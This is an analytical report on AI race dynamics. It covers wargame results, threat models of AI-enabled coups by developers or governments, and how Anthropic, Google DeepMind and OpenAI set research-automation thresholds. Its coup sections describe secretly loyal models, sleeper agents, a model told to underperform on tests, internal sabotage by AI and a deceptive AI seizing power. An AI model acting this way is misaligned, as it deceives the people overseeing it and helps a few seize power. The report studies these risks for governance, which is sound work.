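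An attack on an AI project could backfire in a similar way. If a data centre were destroyed, the developer would lose chips and time, but its researchers would keep their knowledge and might have copies of the model elsewhere. Their government would also have a stronger reason to fund the work and hide it. The attacker would gain most if the project depended on one site or if a few months' delay were enough to change who won.

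### How the simulated races work

None of these cases involved a technology that speeds up its own development. Simulation exercises can include such a technology and put players in the position of a follower who fears being left behind, but the designers must decide in advance how AI progresses.

In the game Intelligence Rising, four teams play as two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to invest in AI research, without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator works out the results. The game tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and a predefined "technology tree" shows which advances depend on others.

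Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They report that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. Players repeatedly made international agreements but had recurring trouble keeping them robust. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change a game's direction.

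These lessons come from structured interviews with three senior facilitators, and three of the paper's four authors helped develop the game. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. It also starts from conditions that resemble a race, so it cannot show whether governments and companies would choose to start one.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter, at two hours each. Players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president in a crisis. Girven counts 52 sessions over about a year, each using one of nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players a session. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations on its page about the games.

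*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company tells the government that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for support.

The players all had the same information about American and Chinese progress, but they recommended different responses because they disagreed about what being first would mean. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

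In another scenario, Cyber Surprise, the United States appears to be behind. In *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, American intelligence discovers a Chinese AI system finding and repairing software weaknesses at unprecedented speed. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, but nobody can prove that China is responsible.

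Across six sessions, many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging the system or exploiting American access before it disappeared. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it", and some suggested trying to acquire the model. They knew little about what the Chinese system could do or how far comparable American models had advanced. The exercise is the clearest support for the claim that a suspected lead can provoke a preventive attack, although the players had only two hours to weigh the risk.

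The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and its team has since run more. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes one with about a dozen players, whose roles included a US president, the president's chief of staff and an AI system, which Adler played. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. The AI became better at training its successors on the forecast's schedule, and a dice roll decided its values.

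Two variants of the exercise show how much the starting assumptions matter. When the American government was competent, worried about AI and committed to an international pause, the human players won easily. When the organisers gave those qualities to China instead, the AIs won easily, partly because China had much less leverage than the United States. Each variant was played only once, so luck could also explain part of the difference.

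### Exercises in 2026

RAND finished a series of seven games called Societal Warfare in April 2026. In its scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the series, players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. Attribution was also a problem in Cyber Surprise. But the scenario made China attack, so the games cannot show that a real Chinese government would.

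In July, members of two House committees played a war game at CSIS, a research institute in Washington, in which China used AI-enabled cyberattacks against American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The scenario began with a large Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027. An AI agent trained on public documents about both countries' cyber strategies simulated attacks on freight rail, ports and utilities.

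Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' participation, said in a statement published by the House Committee on Homeland Security that it was time to gain "a decisive American lead in the AI race". The argument for precaution treats such a lead as dangerous. The members had spent the exercise defending against Chinese attacks, so they had little reason to consider how the Chinese government would view a decisive American lead.

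Researchers have also run simulations with AI models instead of human players. In *AI Arms and Influence (2026)*, three models played 21 simulated nuclear crises, with over 300 turns in all. Games between models are easy to repeat under different conditions, but these games simulated nuclear crises rather than AI races, and the choices of language models are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do.

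### Where the evidence agrees with the theory

History and simulated AI races both support the claim that governments consider attacking when they expect a large and lasting loss of power. Some analysts already apply this thinking to AI. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes discusses responding with cyberattacks, sabotage or, as the most dangerous option, bombing if China approaches AGI first.

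The historical cases and the simulated races differ in how often fear of a shift in power led to action. Governments usually decided against force, even when they feared a hostile country would get its first nuclear weapon. Players in Cyber Surprise were much more willing to escalate. Real officials have more to lose, more time to think and allies to consult, so the historical record is probably the better guide to how often a government would start an open war. It is less useful for predicting covert sabotage.

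Even the historical evidence is limited. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, describes a tension between historians, who embrace context and uncertainty, and policymakers, who want general lessons. Historians can establish what officials said about preventive war in 1949 or 1964, but they have a harder time proving which of the officials' reasons prevented it. The cases also overlap, with Israel, Iraq and the United States appearing repeatedly.

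Nuclear programmes are also easier to detect than AI research. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, specialised and hard to move, yet American intelligence misjudged the nuclear programmes of the Soviet Union, China and Iraq. If the United States had planned to strike just before the date the CIA expected for the first Soviet bomb, it would have been years too late. A government watching a rival's data centres would have even less evidence.

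The evidence is weakest on whether restraint by the leader would help. The Baruch Plan is only one failed attempt, and the United States intended to keep its bombs until the controls worked. In the RAND exercises, the players are all American officials and the scenario sets China's actions, so the exercises cannot show whether Beijing would believe an American promise to slow down. A more useful exercise would have separate teams for the leader and the follower, and run the same race many times with and without restraint that the follower could verify.

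## How a leading developer or its officers could gain illegitimate power

A runaway lead could also endanger people in the leader's own country. If one company's AI were far better than anything its government or competitors had, the few people in charge of it might use it to take political control. No company is known to have tried this. The concern rests on threat analysis, which can show how a takeover might work but not how likely it is.

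The fullest analysis of this risk is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published with Forethought in April 2025. It covers AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. These abilities were far beyond those of any system that existed at the time.

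### How AI could replace a plotter's helpers

Taking over a country requires help from many people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders, and enough people have to keep working to sustain the economy. Any of them can refuse. In 1973, two senior officials at the US Justice Department left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. A third official then fired the prosecutor, so refusals don't always stop an order, but they can alert everyone else.

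Forethought describes three risk factors that would make such refusals matter less. One is *singular loyalty*, where AI workers openly obey one leader. If an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority, the robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

Another route is *secret loyalty*, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but actually works for someone else. A chief executive who had replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might eventually design or control military robots. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy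 to discover, and detection methods may improve.

The remaining risk factor is *exclusive access*, where a few people can use AI abilities that nobody else can match. A plotter would normally need many hackers, engineers and strategists, any of whom might expose the plot. A plotter with exclusive access could use AI to do their work instead. If everyone had equally good AI, different groups could keep each other in check.

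| Risk factor | Whose help the plotter no longer needs | Must the government or army already use AI widely? | Does it require a capability lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Soldiers and officials who might refuse an order | Yes | No |
| Secret loyalty | Soldiers and officials, without their superiors knowing | Yes | No, but a lead makes it harder to detect |
| Exclusive access | Experts who might refuse or inform on the plot | No | Yes |

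Singular loyalty would be a problem even if no developer had a lead, because an army could buy dangerously obedient robots from any of ten equally good companies. A lead matters more for secret loyalty, because outside auditors may need AI about as good as the developer's to find it. Competitors' systems could also monitor each other inside the army, but this would work poorly if one company were far ahead. Forethought therefore considers the risk serious with several comparable developers and significantly higher with only one.

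The danger of a lead also depends on how many people inside the company share it. In 2025, many employees could use models with few safety restrictions. If AI took over the research, a company could dismiss most of its researchers, leaving only a few executives with access to its best model. These executives could also assign themselves more computing power, which can make the same model much more capable. OpenAI's o1 went from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics test when it used more computing power to answer. A lead is much harder to abuse when a thousand employees share it than when only three executives do, but comparing companies' models would not reveal how many people share a lead.

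None of this requires a misaligned model. Plotters would probably avoid one that was obviously misaligned, since it might not hand over the power it seized. In the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter says a human coup could make it very easy for a deceptive AI to take over, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it.

### What could happen behind company walls

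Outsiders might not notice any of this in time. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue that internal deployment could hide both a sudden acceleration in AI progress and a gradual build-up of power.

To illustrate the acceleration, they suppose that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year and that a company's internal AI raises this to nine times. The company then makes a normal year's progress in six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it doubles the speed of research. If a rival started level and continued at the normal rate, the company's algorithms would be three times as efficient as the rival's after one year and nine times after two.

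Software improvements wouldn't require many new chips or data centres, so people watching for construction or large chip purchases might see nothing unusual. METR could detect a similar speed-up at Anthropic only because the company opened its internal data.

A company could also build up power without anyone planning a coup. Stix and colleagues describe how governments could come to rely on a company's models for advice and critical operations until the company controls things the state can't do without. AI workers would also weaken two traditional limits on corporate power, because they don't go on strike and a company run by them might act faster than human regulators could investigate.

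In one scenario of deliberate abuse, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the company's next model. They may use it harmlessly at first, but later they use it to produce persuasive material, exploit people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes. This abuse could involve very few people, whereas ordinary corporate misconduct usually involves other employees and leaves a paper trail.

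Stix and colleagues recommend that companies:

- extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment, and test models for hidden goals before using them;
- decide who may use each internal model, and for what;
- set up a technical team and an oversight board to enforce these rules;
- share information about internal models with selected staff and government agencies;
- prepare emergency plans with governments.

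They also want researchers to develop "coup evaluations" that would test whether a model could help with a coup and whether it would be inclined to.

Stix and colleagues' recommendation to give fewer people access as models become more capable could backfire. It makes theft and casual misuse less likely, but if the only approved users are the chief executive and five loyal colleagues, it gives them exclusive access. Forethought recommends sharing research-capable models with employees from several teams and with outside auditors, so that no small group has much better AI than everyone else. A company could combine the two approaches by limiting sensitive uses while letting many independent people examine the records. The oversight board that Stix and colleagues propose could do some of this, provided the executives didn't choose all its members.

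### One path from a lead to political power

Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival when AI takes over its research. Forethought cites a forecast by Davidson that gives a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the next four months. If that happened, the company would be as far ahead of its rival as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a much weaker model from about three years earlier. It could then gain political control in four steps.

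1. **The executives gain exclusive access.** They keep the new model inside the company, citing security, and replace most of the researchers who would otherwise use it. This assumes that progress accelerates sharply, that rivals can't copy it quickly, and that the board doesn't object.

2. **They turn better AI into money or the ability to attack.** The company might earn enough to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors, or find weaknesses in government and military computer systems. This assumes that the model's lead extends well beyond AI research, which, as Cunningham and colleagues warn, it may not.

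3. **Outsiders don't find out in time.** *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that governments and the public generally lack basic visibility into how companies use AI internally, and that most legal obligations begin when a company releases a system. The executives could also tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests. This assumes that no employee leaks the truth and that nobody draws the right conclusion from the company's profits or behaviour.

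4. **Staff and the state comply.** During a crisis, such as a disputed election, the company takes control of some military robots and disables others. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In a quieter version, officials accept the company's demands because they can no longer run the government without its systems. Both versions assume that the state depends heavily on AI and that too few people are willing or able to resist.

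If each step has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has a probability of about 6%. That would be alarming in a stable democracy, where coups are rare, but the even odds are guesses. The estimate also leaves out other paths, such as one that relies entirely on secretly loyal military systems.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a useful test for arguments like this. Concentrated power isn't necessarily catastrophic, so the argument must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Here, that explanation rests mostly on the assumptions about secrecy and compliance. There is good evidence that outsiders know little about internal deployment, but no comparable evidence that a modern state would give in to a company.

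The attack in the last step is now somewhat easier to imagine. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, an individual's 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Claude Mythos reduces the number of people needed to cause serious political disruption, because it can find and exploit software weaknesses on its own. But plotters would still need an army to have widely adopted robots before they could seize it by hacking them.

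### Whether governments, factories or rivals would stop it

A government can arrest a chief executive, seize a data centre or cut off its electricity. Voters can also act before the danger becomes severe. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. They could ban AI from critical sectors, or let AI-run businesses grow only if they had a record of being trustworthy.

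These powers are a strong defence against a company that openly defies the state. They are less useful if officials don't know what the company can do, or if shutting down its models would also shut down the government's own defences. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The state could then still punish any one of them, but only if the others' models were good enough to replace that supplier's.

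Physical limits are another obstacle. Software can't occupy a parliament building, and robots and weapons take time to build. A company with a four-month lead might lose it before its first robot factory opened. Forethought replies that plotters could hack weapons the army already had, or convert a factory that made general-purpose drones and robots. It also cites an estimate that the operating cost of humanoid robots could fall from about $18 an hour to below $1 once companies make them in large numbers. But the army or the factory would have to acquire those machines first. Physical limits therefore make a sudden corporate coup unlikely early in a lead, but they do little to stop a company from gaining power through persuasion, political strategy or the state's growing dependence on it.

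Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought companies would have to release their best models to satisfy customers and investors. Stix and colleagues argue that selling access could become much less valuable than using the models internally, especially if a company could go from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They cite Safe Superintelligence, a company that says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests it won't release anything before then.

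Companies can also keep customers happy with older models. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, a model released six months late is about 7 points behind the company's best. If research automation made progress four times as fast, the same delay would leave a gap of about 30 points, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Customers would still see a much better product every few months. Commercial pressure makes it unlikely that a company will release nothing, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will release its best AI.

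The best current objection is that several companies are close together, and first place on Epoch's index changes hands often. Forethought acknowledges some reasons for this to continue. Four groups trained models near the frontier in the two decades to 2020, and more than 20 did so afterwards. Developers can also increasingly catch up with relatively little computing power.

Forethought gives more weight to rising costs, faster progress and the possibility of a single government project. It says the industry has many features of a natural monopoly, in which one large supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several small ones. Economists and lawyers disagree about this. *How to Count AIs* says that who will receive the gains from automation is a hard economic question, and cites Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's 2025 paper *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly*.

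So far, the rankings support the objection. But if AI produced three years' worth of progress in four months, even a seven-week lead would amount to more than a year of ordinary progress. Competition is probably the best protection against a corporate takeover today, but it would stop working if one developer gained a runaway lead.

The danger remains even after competitors catch up. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* expects other developers, and eventually open models, to match Mythos's hacking abilities. No single company would then have exclusive access, but many more small groups could attack important computer systems. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave partners such as Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase early access to try to get defences ready before others caught up.

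The post describes the project as a sensible precaution but objects to a private company deciding who may defend themselves. The restriction can protect the public from hackers while also increasing the company's power over everyone it excludes.

### When the government controls the leading company

A government's power over AI companies protects the public only if the government obeys the law. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. They could demand access to a company's best model on national security grounds, and they already have authority over the army, so they wouldn't need to outgrow rivals or hack any systems.

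In one of its hypothetical cases, a popular president orders government agencies to replace staff with AI that puts presidential instructions first and makes only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the president pressures the courts into allowing the change. In another, the United States combines all advanced AI development into a single project in order to control the technology. The project's director, a government official, gradually replaces the researchers with AI that obeys only him, then takes control from the government by building secret loyalties into the systems the army uses.

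A single national project might end the race between domestic companies, spend more on safety and make models harder to steal. But it could also gain a lead of several years, leave no competitor capable of auditing its models and make the army dependent on one supplier. Forethought recommends avoiding such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

The possibility of government abuse also affects who should receive information about internal models. Stix and colleagues suggest sharing it with selected government agencies, some of which could veto certain decisions. If those agencies all answer to the president, this would help the president detect a plot by a company but would not expose one by the president. Forethought proposes also informing independent auditors and legislators from all major parties.

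*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes further limits on governments. Emergency AI systems would shut down automatically after a fixed period, independent boards could withdraw permission to use them, and governments would have to report publicly on how they use AI. A leader determined to seize power might repeal such rules first. It is harder to remove protections that need someone else's agreement to change, such as a supplier's contract terms that the software itself enforces.

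Even a company whose executives have no political ambitions could attract people who do. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* predicts that plotters will pressure, recruit from or infiltrate whichever institution controls access to the most capable AI. A leading company therefore has reason to take precautions even if it trusts its executives, because they may not always be in control.

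### Where influence becomes illegitimate

Companies can legitimately become rich, lobby politicians and sell their products to the state. Forethought distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate power mainly by how people gain and use it. Its suggested rules would require AI to follow the law, and government AI to serve the public instead of one politician or party. They would also bar a company's AI from helping executives escape oversight by their board or shareholders, and bar private developers from researching weapons that could enable a coup unless the government supervises the work.

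One case, which Forethought calls outgrowing the state, is difficult to judge by these rules. Suppose a company with an AI monopoly produces 1% of a country's output and grows by 50% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. After about 12 years, the company would produce more than the rest of the economy. It could buy control of most of the country's resources and become the government in practice without violence or breaking the law. Forethought describes this possibility but leaves it out of its main analysis.

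Such a company could take over and still pass a test that considers only whether its methods were lawful. Stix and colleagues would still see a danger, because they worry about companies acquiring the abilities of a state without elections or constitutional limits, whether or not anyone intended it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which examines human rights in the European Union, finds concentrated power most problematic when the people affected can't understand a decision, negotiate its conditions, switch to another provider or have the decision reviewed. By that standard, a company could have too much power over its workers or customers long before it had any control over a government.

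Legitimate power has to be accountable as well as lawful, so a lawful takeover that nobody could reverse would still count as illegitimate power concentration. A temporary lead would not count as long as courts, voters and competitors could still limit what the company did with it.

Developers have begun to put similar distinctions into their rules for models. *PowerBench* (2026) notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping with illegitimate concentrations of power, and that OpenAI's prohibit helping to erode civic participation. The benchmark measures how much a model helps users who want to shift power, and whether this depends on the users' nationality or language, or on whom the request would affect. It doesn't measure whether anyone gains power as a result.

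Somebody still has to decide what the rules mean in unclear cases, and Forethought finds a problem with each obvious option. If a model follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power over it. If it always defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it interprets the rules for itself, someone might find a loophole nobody anticipated. Forethought's most confident recommendation is to test both the rules and the models on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before anyone depends on them.

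## How developers' frameworks justify their research automation thresholds

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have a research automation threshold. Their main reasons for it are that new risks could appear faster than anyone can handle them and that people could lose control of AI. Anthropic also mentions the global balance of power. Most of the reasons don't concern a company's own lead, though they would be an obvious place to mention it if the companies regarded it as a danger. None of the three uses its lead over rivals to decide whether it has crossed its threshold.

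### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic has redefined its threshold several times since October 2024.

| Version | In force from | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or causes a dramatic acceleration in AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same two abilities as separate levels, with acceleration set at about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year |
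| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI could replace the whole research staff at up to five times the cost, or makes progress twice as fast as it would be without AI |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best extended run without much help from AI |

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Anthropic added one in version 2.0, explaining that AI able to do AI research could greatly increase the pace of development and lead to "rapid and unpredictable advances". In the changelog, which also appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the company added that such advances might end up "outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". It also thought this ability might be an early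 sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

This original reason does not depend on competition, because a company with no rivals could still build models faster than it could test them.

In version 2.1, Anthropic split the threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered the entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 covered the dramatic acceleration, which would now be crossed by roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a single year. That is about two years of growth at the 2018 to 2024 rate, which Anthropic estimated at about 35-fold a year. Larger training runs contributed 4.2-fold, better algorithms 2.8-fold, and improvements made after a model's main training another 3-fold, though this last figure was an informal estimate.

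Anthropic based this calculation on the world's most capable model, whichever company owned it. Other companies' models therefore counted, but only for measuring how fast the best AI was improving. If the leader's effective compute grew 500-fold in a year while its nearest rival's grew 35-fold, the leader's advantage would become about 14 times as large, but the industry would not cross the threshold. If every developer's effective compute grew 1,000-fold, the industry would cross it even though no developer had gained on another.

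In a changelog entry for May 2025, reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic gave a more specific reason for the lower level. It wrote that the dangers at AI R&D-4 generally came from AI systems engaging in "autonomous internal sabotage" rather than depending on stolen weights. A company would need to take that danger seriously whatever its position in the race.

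On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold. But it added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company replaced the whole scheme two weeks later.

### When the balance of power entered the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduces a threshold called "Automated R&D in key domains". It covers AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The key domains are those where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

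This wording first appeared in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic did not use it to justify the AI research threshold in versions 2.0 or 2.1, and version 2.2 only amended a footnote about security. Version 3.4 keeps the wording.

Of the reasons these three companies give, Anthropic's reference to the balance of power is the closest to the claim that a wide lead is dangerous in itself. But Anthropic doesn't specify whose power would grow. The balance could shift because one developer had a runaway lead, because a government took control of that developer's models, or because a weaker state stole one and used it to design weapons. Only the last depends on a security failure, so Anthropic's wording allows for the argument that even a well-guarded model could be dangerous, without committing the company to it.

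The policy also uses the phrase only to identify the fields of research that matter. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, because current systems are probably strongest in that field and their abilities there are easier to assess. Another reason it gives for starting with AI research is that faster AI progress could very quickly bring on the other dangers in the policy, including novel biological weapons and sabotage by misaligned models.

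Version 3.0 also set a much higher threshold for research automation. An AI system that can replace one entry-level researcher no longer meets it, because the threshold now requires a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic moved its concern about sabotage to a separate threshold for AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets. It wrote that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it didn't add any.

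Anthropic explains the rewrite by arguing that the total risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separated the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. The timing could look convenient, since the rewrite came when the old threshold was becoming hard to rule out.

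*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

In rewriting its policy, Anthropic added two considerations that conflict. It now recognises that fast research could disrupt the balance of power, which is a reason for a leading developer to slow down. But it also argues that a responsible developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, which is a reason to stay ahead. The policy contains no method for weighing them, and its separate commitment for when Anthropic is ahead treats a lead as time to take precautions rather than as a reason for them.

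### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

Readers told Anthropic that some of the language in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy needed clarifying. "Doubling the rate of progress" could mean that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies that the phrase refers to capabilities and sets two tests, only one of which has to be met.

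Anthropic's models would meet the replacement test if they could fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do all their work for up to $5 billion a year would count. The company wouldn't have to dismiss anyone, because the test concerns what the models could do. A model that did 95% of the work while a few people still chose the projects would fall short, even if it had greatly sped up the company's research.

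The pace test is meant to catch cases like that. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress, and research automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling. A doubling that came from hiring more people or buying more chips alone wouldn't count. The required pace is demanding, but Anthropic doesn't need to prove that AI caused the acceleration, which would be very difficult.

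To show what doubling means, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient:

3 × 3 = 9-fold growth in a normal year

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. The second year's growth multiplies the first's:

9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in a year at double the rate

An 18-fold gain might look like twice the normal progress, but at the normal rate it would take only about 1.3 years.

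The example also shows why, as Anthropic notes, doubling researchers' productivity may not be enough to double overall progress. If training compute still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient for the total to reach 81-fold. That would be three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one year (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Researchers' output might have to more than triple to achieve this, because good ideas get harder to find.

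An 81-fold gain is much smaller than the 1,000-fold gain in version 2.1, and would be only about 1.2 years of progress at the 35-fold annual growth that Anthropic assumed in 2025. But the 9-fold figure is an illustration and has no separate allowance for improvements after training, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic lowered its standard.

Version 3.0 compared progress with the historical rate from 2018 to 2024, whereas version 3.1 compared it with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic wrote on its website that the update didn't significantly change the policy's substance. In the changelog, it called the changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

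### When AI only makes up for a slowdown

In July, Anthropic addressed a problem with comparing progress to what it would have been without AI. Suppose researchers are running out of easy improvements, and without AI their progress would fall to half its former rate. AI then doubles their progress, returning it to the former rate. Under version 3.1, this could count as a doubling because progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, even though the company's results would show no acceleration.

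Anthropic decided this should not cross the threshold. Under version 3.4, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has observed without significant AI contributions. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models, so one unusually large jump can't set the standard. In the example, progress would have to reach twice its former rate, which is four times the rate people could now achieve without AI.

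Anthropic also tightened its wording about future acceleration. Version 3.1 required only that a continuation of the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", while version 3.4 requires that this seem likely.

Anthropic explains that if AI only offsets a slowdown, progress may well continue at the same pace. The threshold is meant to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which the company admits has been difficult to turn into a workable test. The change is sensible if the main fear is that AI will soon improve too fast for anyone to oversee. It makes less sense if the fear is a disrupted balance of power, because AI could give one company a large advantage over its rivals even if it only keeps that company at its old pace.

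METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Whether this meets the required doubling depends heavily on the choice of comparison. If METR's baseline period counts as the best extended run without much help from AI, Anthropic had just about reached the threshold. But the share of the acceleration that METR credits to AI implies a research speed-up of only about 1.7, which would fall short. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that either conclusion could be right.

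The pace test is also ambiguous about whether AI progress and aggregate capabilities mean Anthropic's or the whole industry's, whereas the replacement test is explicitly about Anthropic's models and staff. METR's estimate was lower when it included models from all developers. If only one company accelerated, an industry-wide average would understate that acceleration just as the company was pulling ahead.

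### Google DeepMind's concern with threat actors

Google DeepMind also distinguishes between speeding up research and automating it. Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, a model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at comparable cost.

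When it announced an earlier version in 2025, the company described these as models that could accelerate AI research to "potentially destabilizing levels". The framework also mentions "structural risks", a term researchers generally use for harms that arise from how AI changes relations between people, companies or states, even if nobody misuses a model and the model does what it should. A runaway lead would fit that description well.

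However, Google DeepMind justifies its thresholds by citing threat actors and society's ability to govern AI. A threat actor with unrestricted access to a model that reached these thresholds could use it to develop much more powerful ones. A threat actor here is somebody who steals or misuses Google's model, so there would be none if Google kept the model secure and used it to move far ahead of everyone else.

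The concern about governance is broader, because a government could be just as unprepared for rapid progress at Google as for rapid progress by someone who stole a model. This would justify precautions even if the model were aligned and secure. But the concern is about speed, so it would apply equally if ten companies advanced together.

### OpenAI's concern with human control

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (2025) calls the relevant ability "AI self-improvement" and says this ability could unlock helpful capabilities faster but also create "new challenges for human control of AI systems".

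A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. As evidence of this, OpenAI would accept either an AI agent that is better than human research scientists or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time that a comparable improvement took in 2024, with the faster pace lasting several months.

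The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that this second sign would come too late, since about three years of progress could accumulate before it triggered the threshold. It points out that Anthropic requires a doubling, whereas OpenAI requires a fivefold acceleration. It also complains that OpenAI hasn't defined a "generational improvement" or "several months", and that in the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators.

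The three-year figure depends on what "several months" means. Seven months at five times the normal pace would produce 35 months of progress, but three months would produce only 15. OpenAI could also declare a model Critical earlier if it recognised a superhuman research agent. The objection is strongest if nobody can agree whether the agent is superhuman, because OpenAI would then have to wait for several months of faster progress before declaring the model Critical.

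A lead could grow a great deal during that wait. A follower that starts six months behind and achieves the same fivefold acceleration six months after the leader would by then be 30 months of ordinary progress behind. If "several months" means six or more, the gap would reach its full size by the time the leader's pace could confirm that the leader had crossed the threshold.

As an alternative, the post proposes halting when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has crossed two months. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. This threshold would be easier to check than OpenAI's definition if METR could build reliable tests from tasks that take people months. But it measures what one developer's model can do, so it also wouldn't show how far behind that developer's rivals were.

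### What became of OpenAI's rewrite

In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its framework. OpenAI's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was less specific. The company wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security safeguards across training and deployment, and to better reflect future models and the environments they work in.

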